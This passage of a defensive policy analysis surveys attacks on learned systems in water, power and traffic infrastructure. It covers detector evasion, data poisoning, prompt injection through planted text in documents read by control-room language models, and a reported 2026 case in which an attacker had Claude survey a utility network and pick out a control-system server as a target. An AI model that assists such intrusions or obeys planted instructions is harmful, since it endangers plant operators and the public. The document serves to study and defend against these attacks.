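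The form of human oversight depends on what the model does. If it only makes recommendations, they can go through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. CISA is more wary of AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can grow before anyone notices it, so it asks for points at which a person has to step in.

### Sending data out without letting commands in

CISA prefers designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system, which has no standing connection back, so an intruder who takes over the AI system has no route to the plant's pumps.

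This does little against evasion, since false readings are exported along with true ones. But it limits the damage, because a model given false readings can give bad advice or fail to raise an alarm but cannot open a valve. The exported data also needs protection. The black-box attack on the WADI water plant needed records of normal operation, which may be easier to steal from an office database than from a control network. CISA warns that attackers can use centralised plant data to plan more targeted damage.

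Many plants don't follow this design. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) describes a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training and research company, on AI threats to OT. Among operational AI deployments, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. Another 26% of respondents were unsure whether theirs could. Such a system may combine an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor's equipment, and according to the survey report, none of the suppliers documents whether the combined system can send commands.

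The survey report recommends checks between the AI and the controller that reject values outside the equipment's limits, cap how fast a value can change, flag unusual values and require a person to approve safety-related changes. Suppose a model sets a plant's chlorine dose, and the checks allow 0.5 to 2 milligrams per litre and a change of at most 0.1 per hour. A dose of 4 would be rejected immediately. An attacker would need nine hours to move the dose from 1.0 to 1.9, which gives staff a chance to notice. But an error of 3%, about the size that the message-delay attack caused on the mixing rig, would pass the numerical checks.

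### What to ask of vendors and tests

Because new equipment may contain AI, CISA wants contracts to require vendors to disclose AI features, including where they host the models and what happens to the plant's data. Vendors should also report any sign that their AI can give improper advice. Operators should ask whether the product works without a constant internet connection, and they should control when its AI features are on or off. This control matters most during an attack, because an operator who suspects a model but can't disable it has to replace or bypass the whole device.

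CISA recommends testing first on equipment built for testing, then on realistic non-production systems, and only then on the live plant. It also recommends regular red teaming, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses, and directs security teams to MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI.

The guide does not specify how strong an attacker the test should assume, although the result can depend on this. Islam and Shihavuddin's results for power grids showed that an operator who tested a detector only with attacks transferred from other models could wrongly conclude that it was robust. CISA notes that international AI standards mostly address IT, so operators can't simply take a suitable test from those standards either.

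Few organisations seem to have done such tests. In a survey reported in Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), just over a third of respondents had controls meant to protect AI against manipulation, adversarial inputs or supply-chain compromise. Only 7.6% were very confident in their controls because they had tested them, and 11.9% had formally mapped which AI decisions could affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of operation. The survey's sponsors sell OT security products and benefit from worrying results, but the low figures are consistent with how new the guidance is.

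### How little of it concerns evasion or poisoning

CISA's 25-page guide mentions data poisoning twice, prompt injection once and adversarial inputs once. It never uses the word "evasion". It says briefly that operators should protect their data against poisoning and update their threat models to include such attacks. The US National Security Agency's (2025) announcement of the guide lists six key measures, none of them specifically about manipulated inputs or training data.

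The guide may still help against these attacks. An alternative sensor can expose a falsified reading, whatever the attack is called, and safe operating limits restrict what a deceived model can do. CISA also asks operators to log a model's inputs and outputs, which investigators could examine after a missed alarm. Defences inside the model have a poor record, so it is reasonable to concentrate on the surrounding plant. However, the guide does not help operators judge a particular model. A utility choosing between two detectors could not use it to work out which one an attacker could fool more easily.

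### The DHS guidelines and NIST's unwritten profile

The DHS guidelines of April 2024 were more explicit. According to Hogan Lovells' *Security Snippets*, their category for attacks on AI systems includes evasion, manipulation of algorithms or data, and model extraction. Their four recommendations follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, whose functions are called govern, map, measure and manage. For a learned tank alarm, an operator might apply them like this:

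- Govern: make a named person responsible for the alarm.
- Map: work out what would happen if it stayed silent during an emergency.
- Measure: test it repeatedly with altered readings and record the results.
- Manage: install an independent switch if the tests show that the alarm is easy to fool.

DHS produced the guidelines under Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked on January 20, 2025. A second order three days later required agencies to review their actions under the revoked one and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy. Neither of Trump's orders names the guidelines. Revoking an order doesn't automatically withdraw the documents agencies wrote under it, so operators can still use the guidelines as advice. CISA, which is part of DHS, doesn't include them in the list of further resources in its 2025 guide.

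NIST may provide a replacement. It has announced a profile, a version of its framework adapted to critical infrastructure, which Sheh and Stanley (2026) outline in the two-page *Concept Note*, dated April 7. They want the profile to emphasise adversarial robustness at every stage of an AI system's life. One of their examples, a plant-monitoring system hardened against adversarial input, is similar to the water-plant detectors that researchers have attacked.

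The note sets no requirements or deadline. In June 2026, NIST's *Concept Note* page still described the profile as yet to be developed and invited operators and suppliers to contribute. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page says that version 1.0 of the parent framework is also under revision. The profile therefore can't yet give US operators official, infrastructure-specific instructions for testing a model against evasion.

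### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, applies its main technical requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. Under Annex III, point 2, these include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55, part of the preamble that guides interpretation, describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people and property, but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. One example is a system that monitors water pressure.

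Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under its fifth paragraph, they must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the protection must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which manipulates pre-trained components that developers build on
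- adversarial examples or model evasion
- attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model

The list does not mention prompt injection, but the Act describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake, which could include planted text. It is less clear whether a supplier who is allowed to submit documents counts as an unauthorised third party. The best reading is probably that permission to submit documents does not extend to giving the model instructions.

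The word "appropriate" in Article 15 leaves open how large a perturbation a detector must withstand and whether to assume that the attacker knows the model's weights. Unless technical standards supply these details, companies will decide for themselves what is enough.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name. A utility that buys a detector has lighter duties, such as following the instructions, assigning people to oversee it and monitoring how it works. A utility that builds a detector for its own use has both sets of duties.

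These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Omnibus, a law that amended the Act that year, moved the date to December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. Industrial equipment often stays in service for decades, so some private plants could run detectors for a long time without coming under Article 15.

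### Which of the attacked systems would be covered

Recital 55 also states that components intended solely for cybersecurity are not safety components. This matters here because many of the detectors in the research on water plants and power grids exist to catch attackers. The Act classifies components by the purpose the provider declares, so identical software could be classified either way.

| System | CISA's guide | Article 15 of the EU AI Act |
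|---|---|---|
| Water-plant detector that warns of dangerous levels or pressures | Covered | Probably applies |
| The same detector, sold only to catch intruders | Covered | Does not apply |
| National weather model | Outside its scope | Does not apply; Annex III does not list weather forecasting |
| Sign reader in a car | Outside its scope | Does not apply directly; vehicle law governs it |
| Control-room assistant that summarises maintenance requests | Covered if it supports OT | Probably does not apply |
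| Control-room assistant that identifies urgent safety alarms | Covered | Probably applies |
| Face check at a tax office | Outside its scope | Does not apply if it only confirms a claimed identity |

These are readings of the texts, and the "probably" entries could change once regulators start to apply the Act.

Because of the exemption for cybersecurity tools, a plant that relies on its intrusion detector for early warning gets no assurance from Article 15 that anybody tested the detector against evasion. If the detector misses an attack, a tank can overflow regardless of how the provider's manual describes the tool. One argument for the exemption is that heavy duties might discourage utilities from installing security tools at all, and these tools are usually an extra layer of protection. A detector meant to catch both leaks and intruders is not solely for cybersecurity, so Article 15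 could still cover it.

Weather and demand forecasts fall outside the high-risk category for another reason. They can influence decisions that affect safety, but a demand forecast is part of ordinary scheduling and doesn't directly protect equipment or people. If a water utility used rain forecasts in an overflow alarm based on machine learning, the alarm might be high-risk, and its provider would then have to consider false weather data as a possible attack. The weather service would not have the same duty just because it supplied the forecast.

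Annex III of the AI Act refers to the management and operation of road traffic, whereas a system that reads road signs is part of the car and falls under EU vehicle-approval law. For such systems, the AI Act mainly requires the European Commission to take requirements such as Article 15 into account when it writes new vehicle rules. A traffic-signal controller that uses machine learning is closer to Annex III. But if separate hardware prevents conflicting green lights and a deceived controller can only cause delay, its provider could argue that it is not a safety component.

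Control-room assistants are the hardest to classify. Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task for a human assessment. The provider decides whether the exemption applies and must document its assessment. A reviewer who reads only an assistant's summary of a maintenance request may base the whole decision on it, even though summarizing seems like a preparatory task.

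### Can operators fall back on manual control?

CISA wants every AI-supported process to be able to revert to traditional automation or manual operation. If a water plant switches off an anomaly detector that an attacker has fooled, its controllers still run the pumps automatically by fixed rules. Staff need to run them by hand only if they can no longer trust the controllers or the readings either.

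Another SANS survey, the *2026 State of ICS/OT Security* (ICS stands for industrial control systems), covered manual operation. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports the answers of 696 practitioners on whether critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours without central control. Of these, 15% said they were fully capable, 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% did not know.

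The most common answer in the survey was that the respondent did not know, so it does not show that 85% of plants would fail. Some of that uncertainty may reflect who responded. Help Net Security describes the respondents as the people who would run the manual controls, but Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) calls them IT and security professionals, who may never have operated a pump by hand.

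Security leaders were far more confident than the practitioners. All of those surveyed expected their plants to keep running through a full IT compromise, 38% indefinitely on isolated control systems and 62% temporarily on manual controls. The comparison is limited because an IT compromise can leave the control systems working, while the practitioners had to imagine losing central control. The leadership sample was also smaller. Only 58% of the leaders' tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imagined incident, required plant managers and frontline staff to take part.

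Earlier SANS surveys asked easier questions and got higher figures. *Critical Cybersecurity for Safer Water Management* (Parsons, 2025) reports that 61% of water facilities had tested and confirmed that they could operate manually, with no minimum time specified. The SANS Institute reported that 56% of organisations in 2023 had a documented and exercised plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity. These figures don't establish a decline, because one crew can run a plant by hand for an afternoon, but running it for more than two days takes several shifts of people who know how.

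CISA warns that staff may lose manual skills if they depend heavily on AI, so even a reliable system could leave a plant less able to run without it. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026 by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, argues that the ability to keep operating through disruption should become a central aim of US policy on AI security. SANS recommends testing resilience plans at least once a year with the operators who would run the plant by hand.

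A hidden attack can also delay fallback, because somebody has to decide to switch systems. CISA advises operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, such as when a model's performance drops too far. But a detector that an attacker has silenced raises no false alarms and may appear to be performing perfectly. Exercises that begin by announcing that the control system has failed don't test whether the crew would notice the problem. Trainers could instead show a false tank level on a simulator without telling anyone, and time how long the crew trusts the reading.

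## How attacks on learned systems differ from conventional intrusions

The 2015 cyberattack on three Ukrainian electricity distributors is a useful baseline for judging what is new about attacks on learned systems because, as far as the public accounts show, no learned system was involved. On December 23, intruders cut the power to about 225,000 of the distributors' customers, causing the first publicly acknowledged outage from a cyberattack. The companies switched to manual operation and restored power within hours.

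### The Ukrainian blackout, stage by stage

SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by the SANS Institute and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, reconstructs the attack:

1. More than six months before the outage, the attackers emailed Word and Excel files to office staff. A message urged readers to enable macros (small programs inside a document), which installed malware.
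2. The attackers stole passwords and moved through the office networks as if they were authorised users. They then entered the control networks through the companies' own remote-access connections, which apparently asked for nothing beyond a password.
3. Each company used different control software, and the attackers learned to operate all three versions. They also prepared malicious software for the devices that relay commands to substations, and very probably tested it on equipment of their own.
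4. On the day, they locked operators out of their workstations and opened circuit breakers from the control screens. One company lost 30 substations for three hours.
5. To delay recovery, they wiped computers and disabled the relaying devices, so that operators could not close the breakers remotely. They also tampered with backup power supplies and flooded a call centre with thousands of calls.

The attackers, not the malware, opened the breakers, using the control software much as an operator would. SANS and E-ISAC also observed no code that exploited a software flaw. The macros, remote access and control screens all worked as designed.

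CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* gives a similar but more cautious account, based on interviews at six Ukrainian organisations. The US team could not examine the technical evidence independently, and it only suspected that the emailed malware had helped the attackers get passwords.

The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) at George Mason University reports that the outage lasted less than ten hours and considers its overall impact relatively low for a country of over 40 million people. But the companies were still running their networks under constraints two months later.

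### Intruders who use AI

Two cases from 2026 show attackers using AI as a tool for this kind of intrusion. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes an attack on a water and drainage utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico, part of a campaign against several Mexican government organisations. Dragos analysed more than 350 files from the campaign, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. The unknown attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and write tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data.

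An attacker got into a utility's office network in January 2026 and had Claude survey it. Claude identified a server that connected the office to the control systems and rated it a valuable target, although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in such systems. An automated attempt to guess the server's password failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems. Dragos judged that the attacker's AI models added no new ways of attacking industrial equipment but cut the time to develop tools from days or weeks to hours.

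On August 19, 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA reported a similar pattern in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. PLCs, or programmable logic controllers, are the small computers that run pumps, valves and machines. The attackers looked for controllers that were reachable from the internet and had outdated software or poor protection, then used AI-written scripts disguised as monitoring tools. The agencies believe the attackers were exploring their targets and preparing to disrupt them later. The advisory describes no physical damage so far and does not name the attackers, though Infosecurity Magazine points to earlier US warnings about Iranian hackers targeting industrial systems.

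Both cases involved familiar weaknesses, such as exposed devices and poor passwords, which would make a plant just as vulnerable if it had no learned system.

### What the attacker needs

The table compares the Ukrainian intrusion with the six kinds of system that researchers or criminals have attacked by feeding them false or misleading data.

| Target | Flaw used | Access needed | Knowledge needed |
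|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian distributors (intrusion) | Staff enabled macros; remote access relied on passwords | Office network, then control network | How to operate each company's control software |
| Power grid measurements | The residual test accepts consistent false data; learned detectors have blind spots | Several meters or their communication links | Properties of the lines; for a learned detector, its weights or a surrogate |
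| Water-plant detectors | The detector accepts anything that resembles normal operation | Control network, or a single sensor | From none (replay) to a full copy of the detector |
| Weather and demand forecasts | Small, well-chosen input changes can move the forecast a long way | A satellite's data or a temperature supplier's | Weather: the model's weights. Demand: past data or queries |
| Road traffic | Sign readers rely on learned patterns; signal controllers trust vehicle reports | The roadside, or radio messages from vehicles | From almost none to a surrogate |
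| Face checks | The liveness test fails; the server trusts the phone's camera | The attacker's own phone | Which movements the check requests |
| Control-room language models | The model does not separate data from instructions | Permission to send a document | That a model will probably read it |

Not all of these flaws come from learning. Engineers wrote the grid's state estimator and the I-SIG traffic planner by hand, and the Shanghai tax platform failed partly because its designers assumed that pictures came from a camera. Any program that relied on the same input would fail in the same way.

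The access required varies even more across the table. An attacker who wants to hide from a water plant's detector has usually already reached the control network, as the Ukrainian intruders had, while a contractor only has to send the maintenance request that the grid operator was expecting.

Knowledge of the model can partly substitute for access. On the WADI water network, an attacker with a copy of the detector could hide by altering far fewer sensors than one who replayed old readings. Such knowledge made little difference in attacks that used false traffic reports.

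The Ukrainian attackers had to learn three control systems, but they needed no mathematics. AI may now make knowledge of control systems easier to acquire. Dragos saw no sign that the attacker in Mexico understood industrial systems, and Claude supplied that knowledge.

### What happens after the attack

| Target | Traces left | Repair | Repeatability | Control over the physical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
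| Ukrainian distributors (intrusion) | Malware, logins, wiped computers | Change passwords, rebuild computers, replace devices | Needs a new way in after repairs | Direct |
| Power grid measurements | False readings; perhaps tampered meters | Protect key meters or vary the lines' properties | Possible until the grid or its defences change | Indirect, through the operator's decisions |
| Water-plant detectors | Sometimes only the false readings | Remove the intruder; add independent sensors | Possible while access lasts | None from fooling the detector; direct if a false reading also reaches the controller |
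| Weather and demand forecasts | Small errors in stored data | Compare suppliers and models | The attacker has to renew it for later forecasts | Indirect, through whoever relies on the forecast |
| Road traffic | Altered signs; signed radio messages | Replace the sign; add roadside sensors | Often works again on the same system | Strong for signals, weak for the cars tested |
| Face checks | Pictures, accounts, payments | Improve the liveness test; limit new accounts | High, with many stolen identities | None; the gain is usually money |
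| Control-room language models | The planted text | Restrict what the model can do | Easy to resend, but the response may vary | None unless a person or program acts on the output |

Planted text and forged selfies usually stay on file, but when a sensor reading is false, there may be no true reading to compare it with. Conventional intruders can destroy evidence too, and in Ukraine they deleted some logs. But the owner of a wiped computer can at least see that something happened, whereas when an alarm fails to go off, the owner sees the same thing as on a day without incident.

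Some repairs fix more than others. A road crew can quickly replace an altered sign, but the sign reader remains just as easy to fool. A roadside sensor that counts cars fixes more because it works against any false report. In Ukraine, changing the stolen passwords and requiring a second proof of identity would have closed the attackers' route, though they might have found another.

How often a system gets new input partly determines whether an attack on it can be reused. A fraudster can use a successful method with many stolen identities, but a false weather forecast may be out of date within hours.

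The last column shows the clearest advantage of conventional intrusion for a saboteur. Opening a breaker cuts power at once, and the attacker can know beforehand which customers will lose it. A false forecast or misleading summary only changes what somebody believes, so the physical result depends on what that person does next. The exceptions are attacks in which a machine acts on the false data automatically, as when a controller keeps filling a tank because a sensor shows it as nearly empty.

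Conventional attacks also have a record of physical effects. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* reports that Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells industrial security products, counted 57 cyberattacks with physical impact worldwide in 2025. MITRE's case studies contain no comparable record for attacks on learned systems.

### A new kind of attack?

Comiter (2019), in the Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, argues that attacks on AI are fundamentally different from conventional ones. In his account, a conventional attack exploits a programmer's or user's mistake, which somebody can correct. A learned model can fail even if nobody made a mistake, because it relies on brittle patterns in its training data. There is nothing to patch, the attacker may not need a computer, and the owner may be unable to tell an attack from poor performance.

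Nearly all attacks using altered stop signs failed in tests on commercial cars. These results cast doubt on a scenario in which a terrorist, on foot and with only tape, halts a city's transport system by altering stop signs at its largest intersections.

Comiter argued more convincingly that technical difficulty would not deter attackers. He pointed to deepfakes, which amateurs could make once someone had packaged the method in a simple tool. Criminals have likewise sold forged videos for getting past face checks, some for as little as 2 yuan.

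Comiter's claim that these attacks need no bug doesn't distinguish them from conventional intrusions as much as it seems to, because the Ukrainian attackers apparently didn't need one either. Comiter does count users' mistakes, as well as programmers' bugs, among the causes of conventional intrusions, and the Ukrainian companies could correct their mistakes. The important part of his thesis is therefore whether the weakness can be repaired.

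The owner of the three-sensor alarm could retrain it, but the new weights would have their own weak spots. Comiter therefore recommends making attacks harder and limiting how much depends on AI.

Patching can also be less effective against conventional flaws than it seems, because a flaw that the owner never patches is as useful to an attacker as one that nobody can patch. The attackers in the Siemens advisory look for controllers with known weaknesses, and the agencies urge owners to install updates that already exist.

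### The case for simpler attacks

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that real attackers, unlike those most research assumes, get past machine learning with simple tactics, such as cropping and blurring images on phishing pages. (A gradient measures how a model's output responds to changes in each input.) Four of the six researchers worked at companies, including Meta and Norton Research Group, where they were probably better placed than most academics to see real attacks. In a conference talk, *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?*, Anderson and Roundy (2023) describe 11 evasion tactics that phishers use.

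*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that outsiders normally can't query the models that monitor network traffic or see their gradients. It also says there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade such a model in a real intrusion, but it takes this claim from Apruzzese and colleagues, so it isn't independent evidence. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) words the finding more carefully, saying that Apruzzese and colleagues were unable to identify such an attacker.

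The careful wording is better because investigators can rarely tell from an altered input how the attacker found it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who follows much the same steps as a gradient-based attack but tries random changes and keeps the best. On the three-sensor alarm, this attacker would nudge one reading at a time and keep each change that lowered the score. If no reading could move by more than 0.1, they would eventually reach (0.9, 0.9, 0.1), the same readings an attacker could calculate directly from the weights. An investigator who saw only those readings couldn't tell which method had produced them.

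Smith and Ingram (2025), of Sandia National Laboratories in the US, raise a different objection in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*. They argue that attacking the software and computers around a model is often more practical than calculating a deceptive input. For instance, an intruder who can edit the three-sensor alarm's settings could raise its threshold from 1 to 2. The emergency reading of 1.3 would then not trigger the alarm, even with the sensors unchanged.

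This assumes that the attacker already has access to the system. That is reasonable for a plant whose control network an intruder has entered, but much less so for a tax office's face check, where breaking into the server would be far harder than holding up a phone.

Smith and Ingram also think that intruders' aims are changing. Besides stealing data or gaining more privileges, an intruder may now want to slow an AI system down, flood it with false alarms or make it less accurate. Intruders can also get in through the model itself. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and loading one could run hidden code. A utility that downloaded a ready-made detector from such a site might let in a conventional intruder.

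### How much can outsiders reach?

The dispute depends partly on how much access companies give outsiders. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who worked with AI. Only 4.1% described systems that outsiders could attack with white-box evasion, but 34.6% described systems open to black-box evasion. For 71.6%, outsiders could not access the training data.

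Their figures on query limits don't match the number of queries that attacks in research typically use. Of the 11 black-box attacks they compared, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range. More than a third allowed no queries, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about 24% allowed more than 1,000 or any number. An attack that needs 1,000 queries would be possible on roughly a quarter of these systems. Attackers targeting the others would have to use very few queries or a surrogate model.

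Even if outsiders cannot reach a company's training data, an attacker might alter public sources before the company collects data from them. Among respondents whose data outsiders could not reach, only 47.1% said that none of it came from public sources. Almost half of all respondents also adapted models that someone else had trained.

These results are weak evidence about power and water utilities. Healthcare, cybersecurity and the car industry together accounted for almost 40% of respondents, and about a quarter of participants left at least one of the main access questions unanswered. The survey also measured only the access that companies grant, and a successful intrusion can quickly change what an attacker can access.

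More recent surveys of industrial operators, such as the SANS Institute's on AI threats to OT, focus on protection and network connections. If an AI system can send commands back to the controls, an intruder who took it over might be able to operate equipment through it without having to deceive the model.

### Which cases need a break-in first

Attacks on grid measurements and water-plant detectors usually require an intrusion or physical tampering first. Smith and Ingram's argument is strongest for these attacks, because deceiving the detector mainly gives more time to an attacker who is already inside.

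Evading detection can greatly help an intruder who needs a long time inside a network. Suppose an attacker needs 180 days, about as long as the Ukrainian attackers had, and a detector has an independent 1% chance of exposing them each day. They have a 16% chance of remaining undetected (0.99¹⁸⁰). If evasion cuts the daily chance to 0.1%, this rises to 84%. Evasion achieves very little once the breakers open. The Ukrainian attackers probably got much of the benefit of evasion just by using real passwords, and the companies do not appear to have been monitoring their control networks.

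Face checks, control-room documents and vehicle reports are different because the operator invites input from outside, so the attacker abuses a lawful channel and doesn't have to break into anything. Comiter is right about the access these attacks require. Apruzzese and colleagues, who are largely answering a different question, are mostly right about the technique. The fraudsters used animated photographs and wigs, and a contractor who wants to mislead a language model can start with an ordinary sentence.

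An attack on a forecast does not always require an intrusion, because whoever runs the satellite or supplies the temperatures can falsify the data directly. Anyone else would probably have to break into that organisation's systems, where the forecaster's own security team would not see them. Simple tactics are also not always enough, since the attack on the GenCast weather model depended on gradients.

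### Attacks that combine intrusion and deception

Even the Ukrainian attack included some deception. SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* concluded that the attackers were able to blind the dispatchers as well as change the state of the grid. The blinding was crude. The attackers took screens and computers out of service, so the dispatchers knew something was wrong. A more deceptive attacker would leave the screens working and show false values on them.

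Some research combines the two kinds of attack. In Ren and colleagues' study, the attacker damages power lines before falsifying nearby readings. The intruder in *Poisoning the Watchtower* plants text in a security log to hide the intrusion.

Conventional intruders may already be collecting what they would need for such attacks. According to TechTarget, Dragos found that several groups now study how plants regulate their processes and steal configuration files and alarm data. Dragos interprets this as preparation for physical disruption, and nothing in the report suggests that the groups want to deceive a learned detector. But an attacker needs records of normal operation to train a surrogate for such a detector, so a plant whose records have been stolen should consider its detector easier to fool.

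### Monitoring for both kinds of attack

The Siemens advisory tells operators to watch for connections from unusual computers or countries, activity outside working hours, and changes that match no work order. Watching for these signs could expose intruders before they start falsifying readings. It would not reveal a false temperature from the usual supplier or an instruction inside a contractor's document, because both arrive from the expected sender at the expected time.

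To catch those, an operator has to check whether the content is true or whether the model's response makes sense. This is a different job from network security and requires knowledge of the process. A security analyst may recognise a strange login but not a chlorine reading that is impossible at the current flow.

The two kinds of monitoring should not share a weakness. An independent safety switch is the best defence against many of the attacks on learned systems, but it loses its value if an intruder can reach it through the same network as everything else. The list of targeted Siemens controllers includes some built for safety functions.

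### Finding out what went wrong

After a conventional intrusion, the company can remove malware, change passwords and rebuild computers. These steps may not fix a model that was fooled by manipulated input, because restoring it from a backup brings back the same weakness. Investigators first have to determine whether the cause was an intrusion, manipulated input or an ordinary mistake, which can be difficult, as Comiter notes.

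Good records would make it easier. Suppose that the three-sensor alarm stayed silent during an emergency and that the plant kept its inputs, a trusted copy of the model and separate measurements from other instruments:

1. The investigators run the stored inputs through the trusted copy. If the inputs are (1.0, 0.8, 0.2), the copy scores 1.3 and sounds the alarm. The running version therefore malfunctioned or somebody had changed it.
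2. If the stored inputs are (0.9, 0.9, 0.1), the copy also stays silent. The investigators then look at the separate measurements. If these show (1.0, 0.8, 0.2), the inputs were false, because of either an attack or faulty sensors.
3. If the separate measurements also show (0.9, 0.9, 0.1), the model misjudged a real situation. That may be a design failure, though an attacker can also change the real situation, as with a sticker on a sign.

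The trusted copy must be older than any poisoning. If a detector retrained weekly and an attacker poisoned it over nine months, last month's backup would already accept most of the false signal. Plants that retrain their detectors therefore have a reason to keep some very old versions, even though equipment drift will have made those versions less accurate.

### Working out who did it

Ukrainian officials blamed Russian security services soon after the 2015 attack. SANS and E-ISAC did not say who was responsible, but they inferred from the long preparation and close coordination that the attackers were well organised and well funded. CISA's account includes a July 2021 statement in which the US government attributes the attack to Russian state actors.

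AI tools weaken that kind of inference. The agencies' Siemens advisory says that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to write working attack scripts, so a capable tool is now weaker evidence of a capable group. In Mexico, Dragos found no overlap between the attacker and any group it had tracked before, and the attacker's tools used publicly available techniques.

Deceptive inputs sent through a legitimate channel often identify the sender, for example through the certificate on a car's message or the contractor's name on a request. Investigators may then find it harder to prove intent than to find the sender. A supplier can call a false value in a data sheet a typing error, and a satellite operator can blame poor calibration. A sentence telling a language model to approve the request would be much harder to explain as a mistake.
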